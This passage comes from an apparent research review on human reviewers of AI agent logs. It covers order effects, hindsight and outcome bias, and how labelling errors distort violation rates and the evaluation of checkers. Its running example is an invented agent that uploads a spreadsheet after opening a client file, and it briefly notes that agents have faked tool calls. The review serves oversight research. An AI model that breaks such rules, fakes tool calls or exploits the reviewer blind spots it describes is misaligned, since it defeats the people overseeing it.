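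Participants in the step-by-step group had also rated how likely each piece of evidence would be if the defendant were guilty and if the defendant were innocent. Their beliefs did not differ significantly at any stage from those calculated from these ratings with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability. Yet final beliefs differed by 19 percentage points between the two orders.

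The second study had 95 participants, 93 of whom were included in the analysis. Participants judged the first side's evidence piece by piece and then saw the second side's evidence all at once. Average ratings were 60.7% when the prosecution came last and 55.4% when the defence did, a difference that was not statistically significant. Qiao and Lagnado conclude that recency appeared only when people processed the latest evidence step by step. But the result is compatible with a real difference of up to about 15 points, so it doesn't show that the mixed format eliminates recency.

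These findings conflict with the 1992 prediction that complex tasks, such as judging a criminal case, produce recency in both formats. Qiao and Lagnado suggest that people who judge a whole set of evidence build a story to explain it, and a fact can fit into a story wherever it comes in the sequence. They also acknowledge that their task may not have been demanding enough to make people update their judgements as they went. Eight pieces of evidence is a short series, and Qiao and Lagnado cite two earlier experiments that did find recency in judgements made at the end.

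Most log reviewers give one verdict at the end, which was the safer format in this experiment. But people who build a story from events may forget or play down facts that don't fit it. A reviewer who remembers the running example as "the agent found an address and tidied a spreadsheet" may forget the client file because it has no obvious place in that story.

The experiment tested only running judgements of the whole log ("how safe does this look so far?"), so it is not evidence against dividing a review into narrow factual questions about each step ("did this step send anything outside?").

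### How widespread recency is

Recency also appears in tasks much simpler than a trial. Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins had people judge whether a set of sticks averaged more than five inches long. Two contestants, one paid to argue for "longer" and the other for "shorter", each revealed one stick. The 723 people in the main analysis gave more weight to the second stick.

People can give later evidence more weight even when earlier evidence stays in view. Ashinoff, Buck and colleagues (2022), in *The effects of base rate neglect on sequential belief updating*, showed people eight coloured beads drawn one at a time from a hidden box, and asked after each draw which of two boxes the beads came from. The beads already drawn stayed on the screen. In two online studies, the first with 151 participants, the later beads had more influence. In the researchers' model, each new bead reduces the weight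 of all the earlier ones. With their illustrative factor of 0.88 per draw, the first bead would keep about 41% of its weight by the eighth.

People can differ widely in how much order affects them, even when the average effect is small. *The Structure of Sequential Updating* (Sarnoff, 2025) used a similar task with four signals and found that order affected only a quarter to a third of participants. These people overreacted when the last signal contradicted the earlier ones. Their belief in the better-supported answer was 25 to 57 percentage points lower, depending on the test, than when the contradictory signal came earlier. Many of them ended up favouring the wrong answer.

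Sarnoff also describes work by Kieren and colleagues (2025) in which people overreacted to a signal that broke a streak, then returned roughly to their earlier belief after the next signal. A log reviewer who did the same might be alarmed by the upload at step 71 and reassured by a routine action at step 72.

Practice with feedback may reduce recency. In Wang, Zhang and Johnson's experiment, 140 students judged whether an approaching aircraft was friendly from two clues. Before training, they rated its friendliness 50.8 out of 100 when the reassuring clue came last and 41.9 when the worrying clue did. The difference disappeared after 108 training trials in which students could find out the right answer. In *Order Effects and Frequency Learning in Belief Updating*, Zhang, Johnson and Wang (1996) still found recency in a similar task after 50 trials with feedback, and Tubbs and colleagues found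 it after training people to understand the task and assess the evidence. Log reviewers have less chance to learn, because they rarely find out whether a verdict was right.

AI judges can show recency too. In *Legal Decision Biases in GPT*, the older model GPT-4o rated guilt higher across six criminal cases when the incriminating information came last. The effect was larger when the model rated each case twice instead of once, which resembles the stronger recency people show when they judge step by step rather than only at the end.

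### First impressions

The classic example of primacy comes from judging people. *Learning about causal relations that change over time* cites several studies in which people thought better of someone when the good traits came before the bad ones. Jurors were long expected to show primacy too. *Order as a Form of Persuasion* (2022) quotes a 1968 law article that predicted it in jury decisions with "a reasonably high degree of confidence". Qiao and Lagnado list three experiments, published between 1982 and 1985, that found primacy, but more legal studies that found recency.

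The way researchers ask for an answer may explain some of the disagreement. *Number averaging behavior* (1970) found primacy when people averaged short sets of high and low numbers. It also describes earlier experiments with lists of personality traits, in which asking for a rating after each word produced recency.

Even specialists can mispredict the direction of an order effect. *Do Researchers Anchor Their Beliefs on the Outcome of an Initial Study?* tested a prediction, specified in advance, that people would cling to the result of a small first study when a larger one contradicted it. Both undergraduates and academics instead gave more weight to whichever result came last.

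First impressions could still matter in log review if a reviewer forms a verdict early. *Evaluating the validity of testimony* describes an experiment in which students acting as jurors gave a tentative verdict, which then influenced their final one. A reviewer who decided at step 40 that the agent was behaving well might similarly interpret the later upload charitably.

### Peaks and endings

People tend to judge a past experience by its most intense moment and its end, a pattern called the peak-end rule. In an experiment published by Daniel Kahneman and colleagues in 1993, participants held a hand in painfully cold water for 60 seconds. In another trial, they did the same, then kept the hand in for 30 more seconds while the water warmed slightly. Most chose to repeat the longer trial, although it included all the pain of the shorter one and more.

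The experiment concerned people's own discomfort, and reading a log is much less emotional, so the pattern may not carry over. If it did, it would make some violations easier for reviewers to catch and others harder. If an agent emailed a client list to a stranger, that would be a peak, and the reviewer would probably still remember it at the end. An upload to a file converter looks routine, so the orderly ending would mostly determine the reviewer's impression.

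### Carry-over between runs

A reviewer who reads a batch of logs may also judge each one differently because of its place in the batch. In one of several experiments on this in *Serial-Position Effects in Evaluative Judgments* (Unkelbach and Memmert, 2014), German football referees watched ten fouls and decided whether each deserved a yellow card, the formal warning for a serious offence. Experts had chosen scenes with about a 50% chance of justifying a card. Referees who saw the scenes as a series, in the order of a game, gave a card in 36.4% of cases, compared with 47.3% for those who judged each scene on its own, in random order.

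Unkelbach and Memmert think that judges avoid extreme verdicts early in a series because they don't yet know what else they will see. A referee who gives a card for the first foul has to give one for every similar foul afterwards. In another experiment, judges rated a single gymnastics performance as bad, average or good. Of those who expected to rate only that one, 57.2% chose "bad" or "good", compared with 25% of those who expected to rate eight. Both groups had seen the same single performance, so the difference must have come from what they expected.

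The effect also appeared in two experiments in which 85 students and 16 professors judged videos of oral exams. Weak performances received a failing grade 22.4% of the time when they came first and 30.6% when they came fifth. Strong performances never received an A when they came first, but received one 11.5% of the time when they came fifth.

*The Prediction Order Effect* (2024) reports a different kind of carry-over, in forecasting. Across six preregistered studies with a total of 7,955 participants, people became more likely to predict an improbable result, such as a win for the weaker team, later in a series of predictions. The effect persisted when participants could revise their answers and when they were paid for being right. If log reviewers behaved similarly, they might flag a doubtful run more readily after approving fifteen others. However, reviewers can look up what happened,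 whereas the participants were guessing about the future.

### Order effects on a yes-or-no verdict

These effects can have little influence on judgments about an order rule when the events are clear. If a reviewer knows that step 14 opened a client file and step 71 sent something outside, the other 118 steps are irrelevant, and so is the order in which the reviewer read them. Unkelbach and Memmert likewise expect no carry-over when a foul is so severe that a yellow card is certain.

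Asking for a yes-or-no answer does not by itself prevent order effects, though. Qiao and Lagnado found recency effects in verdicts as well as in ratings, although they cite an earlier study that found them only in ratings. Jurors still have to weigh the evidence for and against guilt to reach a verdict, and a reviewer who answers "violation" or "no violation" from a general impression is also weighing evidence. Naming the two events and comparing their step numbers protects against order effects.

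When it is unclear whether an event counts, reviewers have to weigh the evidence to some extent. Suppose the search result at step 14 looks like part of a client file, and at step 15 the agent writes that it has found only public contact details. A reviewer who gives the later statement too much weight may decide that the agent never opened a client file, and then apply the rule correctly to the wrong facts. The yellow-card results are also most relevant to doubtful cases like this, because a reviewer at the start of a batch may hesitate to set a strict standard.

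Order effects apply most fully to graded questions such as "was this run safe overall?", because the experiments measured the same kind of impression. A company could turn the answers into verdicts by flagging every run that scores below 0.5. In the invented example, the reviewer who finished at 0.93 would pass the run, even though they had noticed the upload and considered it serious at the time.

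## How knowing the outcome changes the verdict

Reviewers often know how a run turned out before they judge it. The agent may report success in its last step, or the company may have requested the review because client data appeared on a public website. Neither fact affects whether the agent broke a rule about the order of events. But experiments have repeatedly shown that people judge the same conduct more harshly when it ends badly.

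### Hindsight bias and outcome bias

Hindsight bias is the tendency to overestimate, after learning an outcome, how foreseeable it was. For example, a reviewer who learns that an upload led to a leak may conclude that anyone could have seen it coming. Outcome bias is the tendency to judge the quality of a decision by how it turned out. A reviewer with this bias may accept that the leak was unlikely but still think worse of the upload because the leak happened. The two biases can combine, since an upload looks more reckless to someone who overestimates how likely the leak was.

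Fischhoff's *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted in 2003) contains the classic experiments on hindsight bias. Students in Israel read short descriptions of events, such as the war of 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and estimated how likely each of four possible outcomes had been, based on the description. Some students didn't learn the result, while others read that one of the four outcomes had happened, whether or not it had. Students who didn't know the result gave a British victory a 34% chance on average, while those who read that the British had won gave it 57%. In all 24 such comparisons, students who read that an outcome had happened rated it as more likely than students who didn't know the result, by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

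In the first experiment in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988), 20 undergraduates rated medical decisions on a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to +3 (clearly correct). In one case, a doctor went ahead with a heart operation that could relieve a man's pain and lengthen his life but killed 8% of patients. The decision's average rating was 0.85 when the man survived and −0.05 when he died. Baron and Hershey told participants about the 8% risk in both versions to isolate outcome bias, so a mistaken view of the risk should not explain the difference.

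Because a doctor might know something that a written case leaves out, Baron and Hershey had 40 people judge gambles on a fair roulette wheel, where nobody could know more than the stated odds. Participants still rated the choice of a gamble about ten points higher, on a scale from −30 to +30, when the gamble paid more. Seven of the eight participants the researchers questioned after the first experiment said that outcomes should not count, but the ratings those seven gave still showed the bias.

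Outcome bias has held up well in the most direct replication. In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) gave the heart case to 692 people online, showing each only one ending. On average, people rated the decision 1.78 after a success and 0.68 after a death. *Replication of Gino, Shu, and Bazerman (2010, Study 2)* did not reproduce a different finding, that chance outcomes affect how ethical people think a decision was.

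The record for hindsight bias is more mixed. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists one successful replication of Fischhoff's study and two failed ones. The successful one had 890 participants and found an effect of 0.60 standard deviations. One of the failed ones, *Hindsight Bias* (Seda and colleagues, 2025), had 431 participants in Brazil and found an effect of only 0.12 with all comparisons combined. Two older reviews of the wider literature suggest a real but modest effect. *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias* (Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues, 2004) found an average effect of 0.39 standard deviations over 95 studies. *The hindsight bias* (Christensen-Szalanski and Willham, 1991) found a correlation of 0.17 over 122 studies, or about 0.35 standard deviations.

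### One run with two endings

Suppose the running example happens twice, with the same 120 steps. The first time, nothing further happens. The second time, the file converter has a security breach a week later and the spreadsheet appears on a public website. The correct verdict is "violation" both times, because the same events happened in the same order.

Now suppose the agent had obeyed the rule. At step 9 it emails a supplier and attaches a confidential price list by mistake. At step 14 it opens a client file, and after that it sends nothing outside the company. The supplier passes the price list to a competitor, and the company loses a contract. The agent has done damage, but the correct verdict on this rule is "no violation".

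| What the agent did | Correct verdict if nothing comes of it | Correct verdict if it ends in harm |
|---|---|---|
| Opened a client file, then uploaded a spreadsheet | Violation | Violation |
| Emailed a price list, then opened a client file and sent nothing more | No violation | No violation |

A reviewer who relies on the outcome will tend to pass runs that ended without harm and flag runs that ended in harm. That produces a missed violation in the top left of the table and a false alarm in the bottom right. In the other two cases the outcome suggests the correct verdict, so knowing it could raise a reviewer's overall accuracy if breaches usually led to visible harm. They probably don't, since most uploads to a file converter never cause a leak. The more common error would therefore be to miss a violation because the run ended well.

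### Whether a yes-or-no rule leaves room for bias

The argument that outcome knowledge distorts these verdicts has four premises:

1. Under an order rule, the verdict depends only on which events happened and in what order.
2. If the log is complete, the later consequences add nothing to what it shows about those events.
3. People who know an outcome let it affect their judgement of earlier conduct, even when it adds nothing.
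4. Applying an order rule leaves some room for that influence.

If all of these are true, knowing the outcome will change some verdicts that it should not. The obvious objection is that the outcome can't affect verdicts on an order rule. A reviewer who has found the opening at step 14 and the upload at step 71 only needs to compare the two step numbers, and a leak can't change which is larger.

Research on judges gives this objection some support. In *Probable Cause, Probability, and Hindsight*, Rachlinski, Guthrie and Wistrich (2011) gave 900 American judges hypothetical cases and asked whether the police had probable cause, the legal grounds for a search. Some judges decided before the search, and others already knew what it had found. Knowing the result affected the judges' estimates of what the search was likely to find but made little difference to their rulings. Professionals applying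 a familiar standard can apparently keep hindsight bias out of a verdict even when it affects their view of the facts.

Palo Alto University's *Negligence Judgments by Judges Biased by Hindsight* summarises a study in which the outcome affected judges' decisions. Negligence depends partly on whether someone could have foreseen the harm, so hindsight bias can directly affect the verdict. Whether an agent broke an order rule doesn't depend on what was foreseeable, so hindsight bias should affect those verdicts less.

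Asking for a yes-or-no answer is not enough to protect a judgment from knowledge of the outcome, as an experiment with 191 Dutch doctors shows. Plaum, Visser and colleagues (2024), in *Using case vignettes to study the presence of outcome, hindsight, and implicit bias*, had the doctors review four cases in which the care ranged from excellent to poor. For each case, a doctor was randomly told that the patient had done well, that the patient had done badly, or nothing about the outcome. One yes-or-no question was whether the care had been adequate.

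| Case | Intended quality of care | "Adequate" with no outcome given | "Adequate" after a good outcome | "Adequate" after a bad outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abdominal pain | Good | 84% | 88% | 44% |
| Trauma | Below average | 31% | 43% | 9% |
| Chest pain | Poor | 8% | 24% | 5% |

In the abdominal pain case, a bad outcome nearly halved the share of doctors who approved of good care. In the chest pain case, a good outcome tripled the share who approved of poor care. These are the same two errors as in the thought experiment. The doctors also showed hindsight bias. They put the risk of a bad outcome in the abdominal pain case at 15% when they didn't know the result and 32% when they knew it was bad.

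The fourth case, a headache with excellent care, showed no significant effect. *Hindsight bias in Emergency Medicine*, from St Emlyn's, describes a similar pattern in an earlier British study, where clinicians judged identical care much more harshly after a death in some cases but not in another. Outcomes therefore seem to affect judgments less when the right answer is clear. Many verdicts on order rules should be clear once the reviewer has found the relevant events, but the outcome can still influence how the reviewer looks for them.

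Knowing the outcome may affect where a reviewer looks. Fischhoff also asked students how relevant each fact in the description was. One fact was that British officers had become cautious only after sharp defeats. Students who read that the British had won rated its relevance at 5.8 out of 7, compared with 4.1 for those who read that the Gurkhas had won. Similarly, a reviewer who knows that a spreadsheet leaked will probably look for uploads and then search backwards for a client file. A reviewer who knows only that the task succeeded has no particular reason to stop at step 71.

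The outcome may also affect how a reviewer classifies a doubtful event. If the rule doesn't specify whether a search preview counts as opening a file, a leak gives the reviewer a reason to read the rule strictly. Baron and Hershey suspected that outcomes affect judgments partly by drawing attention to the arguments that fit them, so they asked participants to rate the arguments for and against each decision. Participants gave the favourable arguments more weight after good outcomes when they judged doctors' decisions about surgery, but not when they judged patients' own decisions or decisions about tests, so this shift in attention can be only part of the explanation.

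Finally, the outcome may affect when the reviewer stops. A reviewer has to check every step after the client file before passing a run. They might skim the last fifty steps after a success, but keep going after a leak until they find something to blame. Suppose a compliant log contains ten doubtful events, and a reviewer has a 2% chance of wrongly treating each one as a violation. A reviewer who reads only five of them has about a 10% chance of raising a false alarm, and one who reads all ten has about an 18% chance. If the leak also makes the reviewer stricter, raising the chance of a mistake to 5% per event, the chance of a false alarm across all ten rises to about 40%. A small change in strictness can therefore add up over a long log, though these numbers are invented and none of these experiments measured when people stop looking.

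### How outcomes affect investigators

Reviewing logs after an incident is similar to the work of hospital investigators, who reconstruct what staff did before a patient was harmed. In *Investigators are human too*, Lea, Budworth and colleagues (2025) tested whether the harm affects how people respond to such cases. They recruited 212 people through social media: 100 members of the public, 71 healthcare staff and 41 people with expertise in patient safety.

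Each participant read about three incidents based on real ones, involving a fall, an X-ray and a wrong dose, and the findings of an investigation. One incident ended in little or no harm, one in severe harm and one in death. The researchers varied which incident had which ending and kept everything else the same. Participants used five-point scales to rate how responsible the staff were, how avoidable the incident was and how important it was to investigate. They then chose up to five of eight recommendations, two of which were punitive.

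Average ratings of staff responsibility rose from 2.99 after little or no harm to 3.25 after a death. The importance of investigating rose more, from 4.09 to 4.73. Ratings of avoidability stayed at about 4 whatever the outcome. The outcome also affected how many people chose a punitive recommendation:

| Group | Little or no harm | Severe harm | Death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 25% | 27% | 34% |
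| Healthcare staff | 13% | 13% | 25% |
| Safety experts | 15% | 12% | 24% |

Across all three groups, 40 people chose punishment after little or no harm, 41 after severe harm and 62 after a death, so most of the difference came from the deaths. A broader score, which measured whether recommendations targeted individuals or the system, did not change significantly.

Lea and colleagues conclude that expertise reduces the bias without removing it. Experts held staff less responsible overall than the other groups did. But the share of experts who chose punishment rose by about ten percentage points between the mildest and the worst outcome, much the same as in the other groups. There were only 41 experts, so this was a rise from six people to ten. The published averages give better evidence for greater leniency among experts than for a smaller effect of outcomes on their judgments.

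The experiment is good evidence that outcomes affect blame, because only the ending differed. It is weaker evidence about verdicts on a rule, since participants rated responsibility and did not decide whether anyone had broken a specific instruction. They also received the findings of a completed investigation, so the experiment could not test whether a death changes what investigators look for. Every case had an ending, so the experiment also can't show how people would have judged the incidents without one.

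A smaller study, *A Qualitative Study Exploring the Role of Hindsight Bias* (Hadjioannou, Lewis and colleagues, 2022), examined what people pay attention to, using focus groups of doctors in England and Wales. Every group first discussed the same psychiatric case, adapted from a published homicide investigation, without knowing how it had ended. Halfway through, the researchers revealed one of three endings: the patient had died by suicide, had killed someone, or had neither come to harm nor harmed anyone.

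Learning the outcome changed how the doctors saw the case, but not which treatment plans they favoured. Doctors who learned of a homicide pointed to passages about danger to others that they had paid less attention to before, while those told that nothing had gone wrong thought much better of the original plan. Doctors became less sure of their own plans when the outcome surprised them, and they constructed stories to explain whichever outcome they were given.

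The focus groups suggest how knowing the outcome affects a reader. A log reviewer who hears of a leak might likewise pay new attention to old passages. The results were preliminary, with a sample of ten, so they can't show how often this happens or how large the effect is. They also don't explain why the plans stayed the same. The doctors may have felt committed to what they had already said in front of colleagues, or the outcome may have mattered less for that question. A group that heard the ending before the discussion would have helped to separate these two explanations.

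### When the outcome is useful evidence

Using outcomes to judge decisions is not always bias. Wittlin (2016) argues in *Hindsight Evidence* that courts should sometimes give weight to outcomes, because a bad result can be evidence of a bad decision. Baron and Hershey accept this when the judge knows much less than the decision-maker did, especially if the decision-maker has a motive to deceive.

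A reviewer of an agent's log can be in that position, because some logging software does not record where a script sends a file, and agents have faked tool calls. If the company's spreadsheet turns up on a public website but the log contains no upload, the second premise of the argument fails, because it assumes a complete log. The leak alone doesn't settle the order of events, but the contents of the leaked copy might. If the copy includes figures that the agent added at step 60, it left the company after step 60 and therefore after the client file was open.

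Outcomes can also help a company choose which runs to read. Suppose that 50 of its 1,000 runs contain a violation, and that 10% of the violating runs and 2% of the compliant ones end in a visible leak. Five violating runs and 19 compliant ones would then end in a leak. A run with a leak has about a 21% chance of containing a violation, compared with 5% for runs in general, so a leak is a good reason to examine a run more closely. For a run without a leak, the chance is 4.6%, which is barely lower than the general rate. If the company reviewed only the 24 runs with leaks, it would miss 45 of the 50 violating runs.

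Reviewers can avoid much of the confusion by answering separate questions about compliance, harm and cause. They can judge whether the agent broke the rule from the events in the run, but harm depends on what happened afterwards, which may not be in the log. Finding the step that caused the harm requires knowing both the events and the outcome, so it made sense for the annotators of *LongRCA Bench*, who had to explain failures, to know how each run had scored.

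The same distinction has been hard to draw in medicine. Zwaan and Singh (2015), in *The challenges in defining and measuring diagnostic error*, quote a definition that counts missed opportunities for a correct diagnosis "regardless of patient harm". They also describe a woman who came to an emergency department with abdominal pain. Her doctor considered a blocked bowel, but they agreed to try a constipation medicine first and avoid a scan. She returned the next day, and a scan showed a blockage that needed surgery. If she had only been constipated, most people would have called the doctor's choice good practice. A panel of experts thought the verdict should depend on how likely and how urgent a blockage had seemed on the first day, which people find hard to judge once they know the result.

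In clear cases, reviewers applying an order rule do not have to estimate what the agent could have foreseen. For example, "Never send anything outside after opening a client file" applies regardless of how likely a leak was. Reviewers would need to make that estimate under a rule such as "take reasonable care with client data."

### Reducing the effect

Telling reviewers to ignore the outcome does little to reduce its effect on their judgment. In Fischhoff's second experiment, 80 students were told to answer as they would have if they had not known what happened. Learning the outcome still raised their estimates of its probability by 9.2 points, compared with 10.8 points in the first experiment, and the difference was not significant. Knowing about the bias doesn't seem to help either, according to *Complexity in simulation-based education* (Motavalli and Nestel, 2016).

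Withholding the outcome is the remedy with the best evidence. In the abdominal pain case of the Dutch experiment, 84% of doctors who didn't know the outcome approved of the good care, compared with 44% of those who knew the outcome was bad. In the chest pain case, withholding a good outcome cut approval of poor care from 24% to 8%. In the trauma case, where care was below average, 31% of doctors who didn't know the outcome approved of the care, compared with 9% of those who knew of a bad outcome. If "inadequate" was the right answer there, withholding the outcome made the doctors less accurate. A company would have to accept some errors of this kind to get verdicts that don't depend on luck.

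News of a leak usually comes from outside the log, so it is easy to withhold from reviewers. The agent's own report of success is harder to withhold because it is in the log. Cutting off the final steps could remove a violation. Masking only the sentences that describe the result would be safer, provided someone checks that they contain no relevant event. Reviewers can also infer the outcome if they know they receive only runs that ended badly. Mixing in ordinary runs would prevent this.

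Reviewers could also record a verdict before they learn the outcome, though the evidence for this remedy is indirect. Many participants in Baron and Hershey's first experiment, who judged the same decision with both endings, said they had remembered their earlier rating and repeated it. When Aiyer and colleagues showed each person only one ending, the effect of the outcome was about twice as large for the doctor's decision (1.10 standard deviations, compared with 0.53) and more than three times as large for the patient's. The two experiments differed in other ways too, so having given an earlier rating may explain only part of the difference. Doctors in the focus groups also kept to the plans they had chosen before hearing the ending.

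Reviewers should write the verdict down, because hindsight bias can also distort their memory of an earlier judgement. Fischhoff describes a study in which people predicted the results of President Nixon's 1972 visits to China and the Soviet Union. When later asked to recall their predictions, they remembered giving higher probabilities than they had to events they believed had happened. A written verdict also lets the company use the outcome afterwards. If a leak prompts a reviewer to change "no violation" to "violation", they can point to the step they missed, and a colleague can check whether it breaks the rule. If they can't point to a missed step, that suggests the outcome alone persuaded them.

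Reviewers who already know the outcome can try to explain how the run might have ended differently. Motavalli and Nestel call this the only remedy that has consistently reduced hindsight bias. They advise no more than two or three explanations, because people who struggle to think of more may conclude that the actual outcome was inevitable. Munnich, Hoffmann and colleagues note that several researchers have neutralised the bias by prompting people to consider alternatives.

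Those results concern how likely an outcome seemed, so they don't show that the exercise would correct a verdict on an order rule. A more direct version for log review would keep the events the same and change the ending. A reviewer about to pass the running example could ask whether they would still treat step 14 as an ordinary search if the spreadsheet had leaked. If not, the outcome is affecting how they read the rule, and they should decide what counts as opening a file before giving a verdict.

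## What labelling errors do to oversight

Companies that deploy AI agents often rely on people to check them. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 306 people who build agents, 86 of whom worked on systems already in use or in a pilot. Only 31 answered the question about evaluation methods, and they could choose several. Of those, 74% (about 23 people) used human checking, often alongside other methods, while 52% used AI judges and 42% used fixed rules. Respondents weren't asked which method mattered most, so the 74% figure doesn't show that deployed agents depend mainly on human evaluation.

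Pan and colleagues also report that 68% of 60 agents took at most ten steps before a person intervened. Ten steps are far easier to review than the 120 in the running example. But these answers date from 2025, and many teams had kept runs short because they didn't trust the agents to go further. Teams may allow longer runs as agents improve.

In the same study's interviews, every team with an AI judge also used human reviewers, who checked the cases where its verdict was uncertain and, in some teams, a random sample of the rest. *Results-Actionability Gap* (2026) likewise found that practitioners wanted automated evaluation but still depended on human judgement. The developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed settled for "efficient, not perfect" oversight. Passi and Singh object in *The Oversight Fallacy* that companies often treat users as the safety mechanism without giving them the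 authority or resources to supervise an agent.

### One reviewer and 10,000 runs

Suppose a company reviews 10,000 runs, and 1% of them break an order rule. Its reviewers have a sensitivity of 0.70 and a specificity of 0.95. These values are invented, since nobody has measured them for order rules on long logs.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with a violation | 70 | 30 | 100 |
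| Compliant runs | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 565 | 9,435 | 10,000 |

The reviewers judge almost 95% of runs correctly, but only 70 of the 565 runs they flag, or about 12%, contain a violation. They also miss 30 violations. If the company reported the share of flagged runs as its violation rate, it would report 5.65%, more than five times the true rate.

False alarms are the main reason so few flags are real. If the reviewers caught every violation but raised the same number of false alarms, only 17% of their flags would be real. If they still caught 70 violations but raised false alarms on 1% of compliant runs instead of 5%, the share would rise to 41%. When violations are rare, a small improvement in specificity raises this share more than a large improvement in sensitivity.

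### Scoring a checker against human verdicts

Now suppose the company buys a program that checks order rules perfectly. It flags exactly the 100 runs with a violation. The company tests it by comparing the program's output with the reviewers' verdicts.

The reviewers agree with 70 of the program's 100 flags, so its precision (the share of its flags that the labels confirm) appears to be 70%. The program flags 70 of the 565 runs that the reviewers labelled as violations, so its recall (the share of labelled violations that it finds) appears to be 12%. Both true figures are 100%. A perfect checker's apparent precision always equals the reviewers' sensitivity, and its apparent recall equals the share of the reviewers' flags that are real violations.

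Overall accuracy is no better a guide for choosing a program. The perfect program matches the reviewers on 94.75% of runs, and one that flags nothing matches them on 94.35%. A company that chose by this score would prefer a program that copied all of the reviewers' mistakes, because it would score 100%.

Researchers often build test sets with far more violations or failures than occur in practice, which limits the damage from labelling errors. In a set of 500 violating and 500 compliant runs, the same reviewers would flag 350 of the violating runs and 25 of the compliant ones. The perfect program's apparent recall would rise to 93%, while its apparent precision would stay at 70%. The phone-agent runs that Wang and colleagues labelled were similarly balanced, so rarity is not a serious problem there.

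Careful annotation also helps, but it takes a lot of work. *OSReward* (2026), a test set for AI judges of computer-use agents, notes that "gold labels bound what the study can conclude," and its three-way annotation and later checks took roughly 800 hours. Less careful labels can contain many errors. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, cites an error rate of about 20% for PRM800K, a well-known set of labels on steps of mathematical reasoning.

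How researchers select runs for human review also determines which mistakes they can find. In *Counsel* (2026), people reviewed only trajectories in which AI judges had already flagged an error. This saved effort and can show how many flags were false, but not how many faulty runs the judges passed without any flag, because nobody read those.

*ScopeBench* (2026), which tests whether agents stay within the limits of an assignment, avoided this gap. An expert labelled 50 runs that the AI judge had flagged and 50 that it had passed, without seeing the judge's verdicts. The expert confirmed 36 of the flags and found no violations in the passed runs, which gives the judge a recall of 100%. But finding none in 50 is still compatible with a violation rate of up to about 6% among passed runs. The recall would also be too high if the judge and the expert missed the same violations.

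Someone can test the labels by rereading the runs on which the program and the reviewers disagree. In the company's case, there are 525 of these, about a twentieth of the total. The program can identify two steps for each of the 30 violations that the reviewers missed, and a careful reader would find that the program was right every time. This rereading corrects the score without anyone relabelling the other 9,475 runs, but if the program were imperfect, any mistakes it shared with the reviewers would remain.

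### Adding a second reviewer

If two reviewers read every run and their errors are independent, the company can flag a run when either reviewer objects, which catches more violations, or only when both object, which removes most false alarms.

| Who must flag the run | Sensitivity | Specificity | Violations caught | False alarms | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer only | 0.70 | 0.95 | 70 | 495 | 12% |
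| Either of two | 0.91 | 0.90 | 91 | 965 | 9% |
| Both of two | 0.49 | 0.998 | 49 | 25 | 66% |

Under the "either" rule, a violation goes undetected only if both reviewers miss it, which has a probability of 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. A compliant run is cleared only if both reviewers pass it, so specificity falls to 0.95 × 0.95, or about 0.90. The company finds 21 more violations but gets 470 more false alarms. The "both" rule takes less reviewing, since the second reviewer needs to read only the 565 runs that the first one flagged, but it misses more than half of the violations.

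These results assume that reviewers' errors are independent. Suppose that in 20 of the 100 violations the agent opens the client file through a search preview, and that no reviewer recognises this as opening a file. If each reviewer catches 70 of the other 80, individual sensitivity is still 0.70, but two reviewers together reach only 0.79 instead of 0.91. A third would raise combined sensitivity to just under 0.80, and adding more reviewers could not raise it above 0.80.

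Reviewers make the same errors when the same thing misleads them, such as an ambiguous rule or a poor summary. In *SearchAuditor*, annotators worked from an AI model's suggestions and only one person labelled each case, so no second annotator could catch a mistake. AI judges' errors also overlap heavily. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that nine leading models, used as judges, provided only about as much information as two independent votes.

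The protocol in *Beyond Final Answers* hid the AI judge's output from human reviewers so that it wouldn't anchor their verdicts. However, the paper's description of the reviewers' files mentions a model's evaluation with the type and location of the suspected fault, so it is unclear how blind the reviewers were. Even complete blinding would remove only the judge's influence, and two reviewers working separately could still misread the same rule.

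### Random errors and errors with a direction

Random labelling errors and errors with a direction can have very different consequences, even when their average rates are the same. An error is random if it is equally likely on all runs with the same true status. It has a direction if some other feature of the run makes it more likely. A reviewer who loses concentration at unpredictable moments makes roughly random errors, while one who overlooks trigger events early in the log, or excuses runs that ended well, makes errors with a direction.

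**Violation rates.** A company that knows its reviewers' sensitivity and specificity can correct a measured rate for random errors, using a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

estimated rate = (flag rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the 10,000 runs, this gives (0.0565 − 0.05) / 0.65 = 0.01, or 1%, which is the true rate. When violations are rare, a small error in the assumed specificity can change the estimate substantially. If the company believed that specificity was 0.96 instead of 0.95, it would estimate a rate of 2.5%, and if it believed 0.94, the estimate would be below zero.

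Errors with a direction cause a further problem, because sensitivity then depends on which runs the agent produces. Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026), in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, work out how far off the corrected rate will be. For an agent with a true violation rate v, the error approaches this value as the sample grows:

[v × (actual − assumed sensitivity) + (1 − v) × (assumed − actual specificity)] / (assumed sensitivity + assumed specificity − 1)

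In an analysis of web agents, three AI judges recognised 84% to 88% of successes among the shortest third of trajectories, but only 18% to 48% among the longest. Long runs may have differed in other ways, so length alone may not explain the drop. Still, an average recognition rate measured mostly on short runs would be much too high for an agent that produces long ones.

Random labelling errors make agents look more alike than they are. With the invented reviewers, true violation rates of 1% and 3% would produce flag rates of 5.65% and 6.95%. The safer agent still has the lower flag rate, but its violation rate no longer looks like a third of the other's.

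Systematic labelling errors can reverse the ranking of two agents. Suppose agent A breaks the rule in 3% of runs and usually opens client files through previews, where reviewers catch 40% of violations. Agent B breaks it in 2% of runs and opens files with an explicit command, where reviewers catch 90%. Specificity is 0.95 for both. Reviewers flag 6.05% of A's runs and 6.7% of B's, so the worse agent looks better. Correcting both rates with an average sensitivity of 0.70 gives 1.6% for A and 2.6% for B, so the ranking is still wrong.

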